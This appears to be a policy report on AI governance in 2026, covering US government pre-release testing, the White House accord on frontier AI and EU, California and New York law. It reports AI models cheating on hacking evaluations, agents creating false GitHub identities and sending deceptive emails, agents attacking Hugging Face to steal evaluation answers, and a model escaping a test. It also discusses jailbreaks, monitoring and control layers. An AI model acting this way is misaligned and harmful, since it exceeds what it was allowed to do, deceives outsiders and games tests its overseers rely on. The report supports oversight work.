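The 30-day window was a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Judging roughly from the British institute's timings, 14 days would rarely allow more than the light and standard stages, while 90 would leave room for the elevated stage too. In a 30-day window, running the first two stages one after the other would leave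 two days for the elevated stage if each took two weeks, or 16 days if each took one. Even 16 days is short for a stage that lasts several weeks. Testers can save time by running stages side by side or by starting on an earlier version of the model.

Officials finished the framework on time but did not publish it. On 4 August, they briefed companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

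Public knowledge of its contents comes mostly from people who attended the meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and only if they are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk. It does not clearly define either condition. The models would be kept in high-security storage, with a log of everyone who used them, and officials from several agencies would take part in the review.

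Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them, and some questions might help an attacker. These reasons don't apply to the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts and what happens when a model does badly. A White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

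Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval, which their own models may have no way to get, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, objected that the framework would not work if only technology companies knew what was in it. The two groups rarely agree, but both complained that officials and a few large companies had settled the matter in private.

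### What companies have fixed

The best-documented fixes date from 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers unusually deep access to their safeguards. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, by the lawyer Whittaker, summarises the work. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and that it fixed them within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws after its release, so customers had already been exposed to them. The British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said that government testers' attacks had led it to redesign part of its defences.

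These fixes are better evidence of an effect than a published safety framework, because outsiders found specific weaknesses and reported them, and the companies then changed their products. The companies' own staff might have found the same flaws eventually, but government testers bring skills that a company can't easily hire, including classified knowledge of how hostile states attack computers.

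The repairs have not made the models secure. According to techUK, a trade association, the British institute found a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests) in every system it had tested by December 2025. But the safeguards had become much harder to defeat. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The institute's advice and the companies' own research probably both contributed to this improvement, but nobody has published figures that separate their effects.

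### Two interrupted releases

In June 2026, the American government went further and delayed the products of two companies. Neither delay happened simply because a routine test went badly.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Three days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company withdrew both models from everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

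Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained an additional filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and CAISI tested it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. The new filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before.

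The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyberattack abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed nothing unique to Mythos, and that several weaker models, including some already on sale, could find the same software flaws. It also said that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government's testers rated the original safeguards more highly than the officials who imposed the ban did.

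Two weeks after the ban, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI released it to around 20 partners on 26 June. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reported that the Commerce Department approved a wider release after further government testing. The public got the model on 9 July.

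OpenAI agreed to the delay but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept useful tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. No public document shows that the extra thirteen days of testing found a flaw or led OpenAI to change anything. The delay may have made the release safer, or only given officials time to satisfy themselves that it was already safe.

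Both companies were cooperating, but not purely out of goodwill. OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, so OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to a company whose release it disliked. The order of 2 June forbids using its provisions to require a licence, but the Commerce Department could still use export law. After the episode, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and a share of its computing power. It also called for regulation that would apply equally to every frontier developer.

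### Late, partial and missing access

Google gave the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release, but on 21 July 2026 it said it had given the American government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

Testing can also come too late, even when a company keeps to the schedule. Under the 2026 framework, officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch. The results of testing a finished model apply to what customers will use, but models can do damage long before they are finished. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the breach of Hugging Face to early May 2026, when AI agents began leaving notes for one another during security tests of an unreleased model. A review in the final month before launch would have missed the start of these events.

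The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The British institute compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models in the summer of 2026 and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open models, performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. An ability that officials spend a month examining in a closed model may therefore be available in an open one within a year. Testers don't need permission to study an open model once it is released, but by then no one can recall it. The British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026.

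### When the test itself goes wrong

Good access doesn't guarantee an accurate result. In July 2026, the British institute reported that models had cheated in all its tests of hacking ability. A model that finds a shortcut may appear more skilled than it is. Tests can also understate a model's ability, because evaluators usually cap the computing power an agent may use on a task. The institute found that raising the cap changed which tasks the agents could solve. An attacker who uses more computing power than the testers might therefore achieve more with the same model.

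Tests can also harm outsiders. According to Nolan, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cyber evaluations that July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The agents created false identities on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to the people who maintain software there. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It disclosed the incident, began building new network controls and real-time monitoring, and in October published an investigation of why Mythos 5 acted this way.

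Government testing is informative because safeguards are removed, so the institute can't avoid this danger by testing only the protected version. It needs at least as much security around a test as it would expect from the developer. The incident also gives companies a legitimate reason to ask, before handing over a model, how a government will protect it.

### When a government wants fewer limits

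A government that tests models for danger may also want to use them in ways their developer considers dangerous. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026, in a dispute over the contract, the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

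The department said that it had no plans for either use and that existing law and policy governed both. It objected mainly on the principle that elected officials and military commanders answer for decisions about war, and that a supplier does not normally get to choose which lawful operations its product may support. A commander would also not want to discover in an emergency that a company's terms ruled out a task.

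Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons by themselves, and that errors could kill soldiers and civilians. It also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with the technology. Officials can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of such records into detailed profiles. The company supported most military uses of Claude and had made it available on classified networks before its main competitors did.

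Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. When it refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might control. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that day. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said its contract contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

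The department had a reasonable argument that a private company should not set military policy, but it could have acted on it by buying from someone else. The designation went much further by threatening Anthropic's business with other military contractors. It also showed every developer that defending a limit on the use of its model could be expensive.

Anthropic nonetheless kept working with other parts of the government. It says it was in close contact with the Commerce Department, the Treasury, two White House offices and national security agencies about the new testing system during the ten weeks before 30 June. But the NSA, whose director decides which models the system covers, is part of the defence department. A developer may therefore hand an unreleased model, perhaps with its safeguards removed, to a department that has punished a company for insisting on limits. Under the June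 order, access should be subject to appropriate protections on use and disclosure, but the public can't see the framework's protections.

### What still depends on goodwill

Government testing is probably the strongest evidence so far that voluntary cooperation can change what AI companies do, because some of the resulting fixes are specific and dated. But the evidence is biased, because most of it comes from the companies and the testers, who both benefit from stories of successful cooperation. Neither has published a full list of the weaknesses that testers reported and companies did not fix.

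At present, a company can decline to take part, submit one model and not another, or allow two weeks when the testers wanted six. It can also launch a model despite a worrying report. A tester could warn ministers or publish the results, but publishing might end the company's cooperation and help attackers find the flaw. CAISI's position changed somewhat in June 2026, when its parent, the Commerce Department, showed it was willing to restrict a model. That makes a warning from CAISI harder to ignore, but it could also make companies more careful about what they volunteer.

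The testers could make their work easier to judge without revealing anything dangerous. For each model, they could publish the date they received it, whether they saw a version without safeguards, how many serious weaknesses they reported and how many the company had fixed by launch. Readers could then distinguish between a company that gave the testers six weeks and fixed nine of ten weaknesses and one that gave them three days and fixed none.

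## What did the White House accord of September 2026 add?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies signed after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems.

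The accord mainly covers who, inside and outside a company, checks that its safety controls work, whereas earlier pledges mostly covered what companies would test and publish.

### What the companies agreed to

The accord has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

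1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
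4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills on a network that should have no connection to the internet. One internal control might be a program that raises an alarm if the model sends data outside the network. The internal team could stage ten fake escapes to test the alarm, and the auditor could repeat the exercise without warning the staff. If the alarm missed three of the ten, the directors would hear about it and have to make sure someone fixed it.

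The accord mainly uses "should", which is weaker than the "will" and "commit not to" of the Seoul commitments. But Mascellino reports that the signatories committed to the measures whether or not they become law.

The accord contains no penalties and assigns nobody to enforce it. The auditor reports to the board committee, and no published account of the text mentions a duty to show the results to the government or the public. If an audit found problems, outsiders might never learn of them, or might have to take the company's word that the directors had dealt with them.

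The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those meetings could matter a lot because the accord hardly specifies what the controls should contain.

### Who wrote it

The idea came from a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. The story first appeared in Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026). According to Stan, Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent round a draft before the companies' lunch with Trump. Huang helped gather support among the guests.

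Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. All these sources are anonymous, but two news organisations each found several, so the reports are probably right about who started the project, though they are less useful for working out who chose the wording.

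This is much better evidence of company influence than there is for any of the summits. The choice of author is also striking, since Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice fourteen months earlier. Anyone who wanted six competitors to sign within a week would have had to write something short and undemanding, though Zuckerberg may also have preferred an accord without penalties.

### Who signed, and what they said about it

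Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Zuckerberg and Huang also signed. More than 30 people sat at the table with Trump, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos, whose companies did not sign. The accord covers the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Microsoft sells, but not Microsoft's own models.

Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution, in a way", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, called the meeting "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence", after the 1944 conference at which 44 countries redesigned the world's monetary system. Unlike that conference, which founded the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, the accord did not create any institution.

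The people who signed the accord were more restrained. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start", and Zuckerberg added that it was something "the whole industry could come to". On the day he signed, Musk said that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". His description fits the regular meetings better than the audits, since the auditors are supposed to be independent of all six companies.

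### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs, Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, also attended, as did Michael Kratsios, the White House official who had rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi. Stan reports that the White House published the resulting commitments that evening.

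| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a training run |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor can see and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far into the future the timeline may run |
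| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether all six companies will use the same standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Who counts as independent |

The pledges remain voluntary. The task force gives the companies somebody in government to answer to, but the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

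The largest gap is that the accord sets no date for finishing the audits. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December 2026, receive its first report in 2028 and still have met every deadline. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards, so an auditor might have to agree a fee and a scope of work without knowing what it will measure the company against.

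The promise about the board committee has the weakest wording. The Jerusalem Post quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, so a company that tried and failed to arrange a meeting would still have kept its promise.

It is also unclear what makes a director independent. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him. A committee of outsiders with no business ties to Meta would be independent in the usual corporate sense, but its members would still depend on Zuckerberg for their seats while reviewing his decisions.

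Finding suitable auditors may also be difficult, because a thorough audit would need two kinds of skill. Accounting firms know how to check whether staff follow a procedure, but may not know how to make a model misbehave. Specialists such as METR or Apollo Research know how to test models, but have fewer people and depend on developers for access to the models.

### How it differs from the 2023 pledges

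All the signatories except xAI had already made the 2023 commitments. They intended those commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues, so the accord adds to them rather than replacing them.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies, later 16 | 6 companies |
| Origin | The Biden administration brokered them | Zuckerberg drafted the text, with help from Huang and officials |
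| When companies check a model | Before release | During training and in use |
| Outside checks | Independent experts help test models | An external auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Models that enter other systems | No specific promise | Controls should prevent it |
| Oversight inside the company | No set structure | An internal team and a board committee |
| Theft of model weights | Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards | Not one of the four layers |
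| Reports to the public | Models' abilities, limits and appropriate uses | No known duty |
| Sharing information | With companies, governments, civil society and academics | Regular meetings between signatories |
| Marking AI-generated content | Yes | No |
| Deadlines | None | None at first; five agreed in December |
| Penalty | None | None |
| Link to law | A bridge to an executive order and legislation | Law "may make sense" over time |

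The accord's most useful addition may be that it calls on developers to monitor a model from the start of training. In 2023, companies promised to test models before releasing them, but testing at that point can be too late to prevent a break-in.

The external auditor is a smaller change than it seems, because the 2023 pledges already provided for some outside oversight. AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) noted that they did not specify who would do it or who would hold the companies accountable. The accord makes the job clearer. An expert who tests one model can report that its safeguards fail, while an auditor can find out why nobody in the company noticed, for example because the monitoring program covered only the largest training runs or because nobody read its alerts at weekends.

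The accord's other main addition is the board committee. In 2023 no company promised to involve its directors, so staff who found a problem might have reported it only to the executives who wanted to launch the model.

The accord omits some subjects that the earlier pledges covered. Because it deals with a narrower set of dangers, the omission of watermarks and research on bias is unsurprising. The omission of security for model weights is harder to understand, because a thief who stole the weights could run a dangerous model without any of the developer's controls. By the end of 2024, the companies also had less to show for their promise to secure weights than for any other.

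The accord is also harder for the public to check, although the directors should know more than they did before. Wang and colleagues could score sixteen companies on the 2023 commitments because those companies published something about most of them. Researchers doing a similar study of the accord could record whether each company had named an auditor and announced a roadmap, but they could learn little about the controls unless the companies chose to release their audits.

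### What the accord could improve

Supporters of the accord can point first to its speed. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed agreement in about a week, and the first deadlines fall three months after the signing. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from first proposal to law. AI agents were already getting into other people's systems, so having even weak controls by January could be more useful than waiting until 2029 for strong ones.

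The accord also gives the companies a common structure for assigning responsibility for risk, an area where Stelling and colleagues had found most safety frameworks weak. If all six companies set up a team and a committee, none has to worry that its rivals have saved money by doing without them.

According to Basu, the New York Times revealed on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Under the accord, the internal team and the auditor both report to independent directors, which could make it harder for an executive to bury such a warning. The directors could still ignore it, but they would find it hard to claim afterwards that they had not known.

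The accord may have some force even though it sets no penalty. The French lawyer Eric Barbry, who doubts that self-regulation can solve the problem, told AFP that such voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", especially when calls for regulation are growing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. If a signatory's model later breaks into a hospital's computers, reporters will know to ask whether an auditor had examined the failed control and what the board committee did about it.

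Such questions would be more effective if the companies had to publish the answers.

### Why critics expect little from it

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is a serious weakness, because several layers of checking give much less protection if they all rely on the same list of dangers.

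Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault has a 20 per cent chance of getting past each of three checks: the controls, the internal team and the auditor. If the checks are independent, the chance that it gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. But suppose the company's standards cover only attempts to reach the internet, and a model instead misuses a password found on an internal server. The controls do not cover this, the internal team tests only the controls, and the auditor checks the company against those same standards, so the fault gets past all three every time.

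A good auditor would ask what the standards had left out. But the company chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to renew the contract, which gives the auditor a reason not to challenge it. Financial audits have the same problem, which American law addresses by requiring auditors of listed companies to work to public accounting standards and publish their opinions. In 2002, Congress also created a separate body to inspect the auditors. The accord borrows the idea of an audit from finance but includes none of these protections.

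The chemical industry's experience is also discouraging, because outside auditors there mainly checked management systems and made no measurable difference. On paper, the accord goes further, since the auditor should assess whether the controls work. Whether that happens will depend on the contracts the companies sign in December. Auditors will learn far more if those contracts let them test the monitoring system by attacking it than if they can only read about it.

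In his main objection, Barbry asked, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" An audit can make careless work more likely to be detected, but the company would still face no fine. He also doubts that an audit would prevent the kind of incident that prompted the accord.

OpenAI's history gives some support to that doubt. In September 2024, the company set up an independent board safety committee with the power to delay releases, but its models still broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The committee may have prevented worse incidents, and it lacked the external auditor that the accord adds.

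It will be hard to know what the accord changed, because some signatories already had several of its practices in place before they signed, and OpenAI had already paused part of its training. If OpenAI reports in January that a board committee has met, it will have kept its promise without necessarily doing anything new. An external audit at a company that has never had one would be better evidence of an effect, particularly if the company then changed a control because of the findings.

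The accord also covers only some frontier AI developers. Microsoft, Amazon and every developer in China and Europe are outside it. An attacker who could not get help from a well-monitored American model could turn to a model from one of these developers.

### A step towards law or a substitute for it?

The accord's last paragraph includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Supporters therefore see the accord as a trial run. Legislators could see which controls the companies found workable, what the audits cost and which problems they uncovered, then make the useful parts compulsory for everyone.

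At the events of 29 September, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not say who would sit on it or what powers it would have.

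Other governments had asked for more. Eight days before the signing, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called at the United Nations for compulsory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, China, France and Russia did not join them. The accord includes a version of the independent review, but leaves each company to arrange its own.

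Earlier that month, the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) had warned that treating voluntary commitments as a permanent solution could lead to a decade of promises without enforceable accountability. By the time of the accord, the United States had already relied on such promises for three years. The Biden administration had at least presented its pledges as a step towards legislation. The 2026 text names no event, such as a missed deadline or another break-in, that would lead the government to start work on a law.

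## What changes when a promise becomes law?

The White House accord leaves open whether its terms will become law, but governments have already written an older promise into law. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write a safety framework, publish it and act on it. The EU, California, New York and Illinois now require frontier developers to do much the same. These laws apply whether or not a company agrees to them, and public authorities can fine a company that ignores them, but each company still decides most of what its framework contains.

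| | Seoul pledge | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2024 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Companies covered | Those that signed | Those offering general-purpose models in the EU, with safety duties for the most capable models | Those training the largest models; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as California |
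| Who sees the framework | The public, minus sensitive details | The regulator in full; the public gets a summary at most | The public, minus sensitive details | The public, minus sensitive details |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

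### How the EU's Act and code fit together

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control. They must also secure their models and report serious incidents. A model counts as one of the most capable by default if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The Act leaves details, such as which tests a developer should run, to the code of practice.

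Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the code. They took comments from nearly 1,000 participants and held separate workshops with the model developers. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to models with systemic risk.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three chapters of the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta signed none of the chapters, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

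The safety chapter requires a framework much like the one promised at Seoul. The company must also name who is responsible for its tests and safeguards, and give the full framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul, and it faced no penalty. If it offers a model above the threshold in the EU, it must now give a framework to a regulator that can fine it. The public may still never read that framework, because under the code companies have to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to reduce risk.

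A company that signs the code has an easier way to show compliance and can expect fewer questions about its methods than Meta, which did not sign. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Act's duties applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, examine a model directly, order a company to fix problems and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, according to Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For OpenAI, a fine of 3 per cent of its 2025 revenue would be about $390 million.

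So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative until then. More than 30 companies received the requests, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Office asked how companies protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release.

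The EU AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the models that had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the Office did so because it found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. Under a pledge, the matter would probably have ended with those documents. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the requests).

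Companies can still fail to report when the law requires it. Soares writes that OpenAI's models escaped a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language, and that OpenAI failed to file the report the Act required. The Commission has acknowledged the failure, but no fine for it is publicly known.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act fully covers such cases. Suppose a model that OpenAI is still testing in California breaks into a hospital's computers in Lyon. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties apply from the start of the model's main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out that the Act focuses on products placed on the market. The Office's power to withdraw a model from sale would achieve little if nobody in Europe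 could buy the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, noted that a company can also say it has shut down the model involved and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators could require companies to restrict models' internet access until they fix the underlying problem.

The Office is also short-staffed. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, roughly one for each company that received a letter (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Several campaign groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to check for itself how much computing power a developer used and what its tests found. They also want the Commission to go beyond asking questions, by running evaluations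 and, if necessary, imposing fines and ordering removal from the market.

### California: publish it, then follow it

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. The law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. All of them must publish a report when they release such a model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year.

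The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must also cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, and the company sends regular summaries of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity or national security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If it changes the framework significantly, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The Seoul signatories had made a similar promise about changes, but under the law, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

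A $1 million fine is small for the largest companies. OpenAI earned that much about every 40 minutes in 2025. The fine would rarely deter a company with a profitable model to launch, though the lawsuit and the publicity might matter more to it than the money.

The duty to report incidents had its first big test in 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's servers to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, in the San Francisco news site Mission Local). OpenAI and outside investigators had published the details themselves.

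The reason is probably a change made in the bill's last weeks. According to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, legislators narrowed the duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The European code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if nobody is injured. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho that settling for the narrower one was a mistake.

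The public will not see the reports companies file, because they are exempt from California's public-records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish summaries without names, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Researchers may then learn how often serious incidents happen, but not which companies have the most.

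SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. An employee whose company punishes them for raising a concern can sue and recover legal costs, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The protection mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something strange in a training run may not qualify. Critics blame late amendments for narrowing eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

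California does not appear to have penalised any company under SB 53 yet. Companies may be complying, or nobody may have looked hard enough for violations, and the state's published material does not show which.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill than California's SB 53 in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the RAISE Act that December, and the final law closely follows SB 53. Its main additions are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations and a new office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It lacks SB 53's special protections for whistleblowers. The law takes effect in January 2027, so New York cannot enforce it yet.

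Illinois enacted a third law in mid-2026, based on the other two, according to KPMG (2026). The Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University argues that the three states could set a national standard in practice, because many developers will probably follow the strictest common rules everywhere instead of running a separate safety programme for each state.

### Bound by its own words

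Neither the three American laws nor the European code sets the level of danger at which a company must stop. California's law is especially loose, since a company could comply by explaining that it does very little about catastrophic risks. The law sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with those risks, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

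A law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to make vaguer promises. Suppose one developer's framework promises that outside testers will attack its safeguards for four weeks before every release, while another's says it may consult outside testers where appropriate. If both release a model after one week of outside testing, the first has broken the law by not following its own framework, but the second has complied. The first could reduce its legal risk by adopting the second's wording.

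Before SB 53, a company that broke an ambitious promise faced some embarrassment. Now it can also be sued, which gives it more reason to keep its promises but also to make fewer. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training even if its competitors continued. The timing is consistent with the law discouraging such promises, but Anthropic cited competition, and OpenAI had loosened its own framework before the law existed.

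The laws limit this incentive. A California framework must address a list of subjects, including the company's thresholds, how it protects its model weights and how it uses outside evaluators. A company that weakens its framework has to publish its reasons, which journalists and customers can then question. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this doesn't prevent a company from openly promising little.

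The European code goes further and requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators for most models with systemic risk, which few companies had promised in their own frameworks. The AI Office can also challenge a framework it considers too weak, so companies gain less from vague wording, provided the Office has enough staff to read the frameworks critically.

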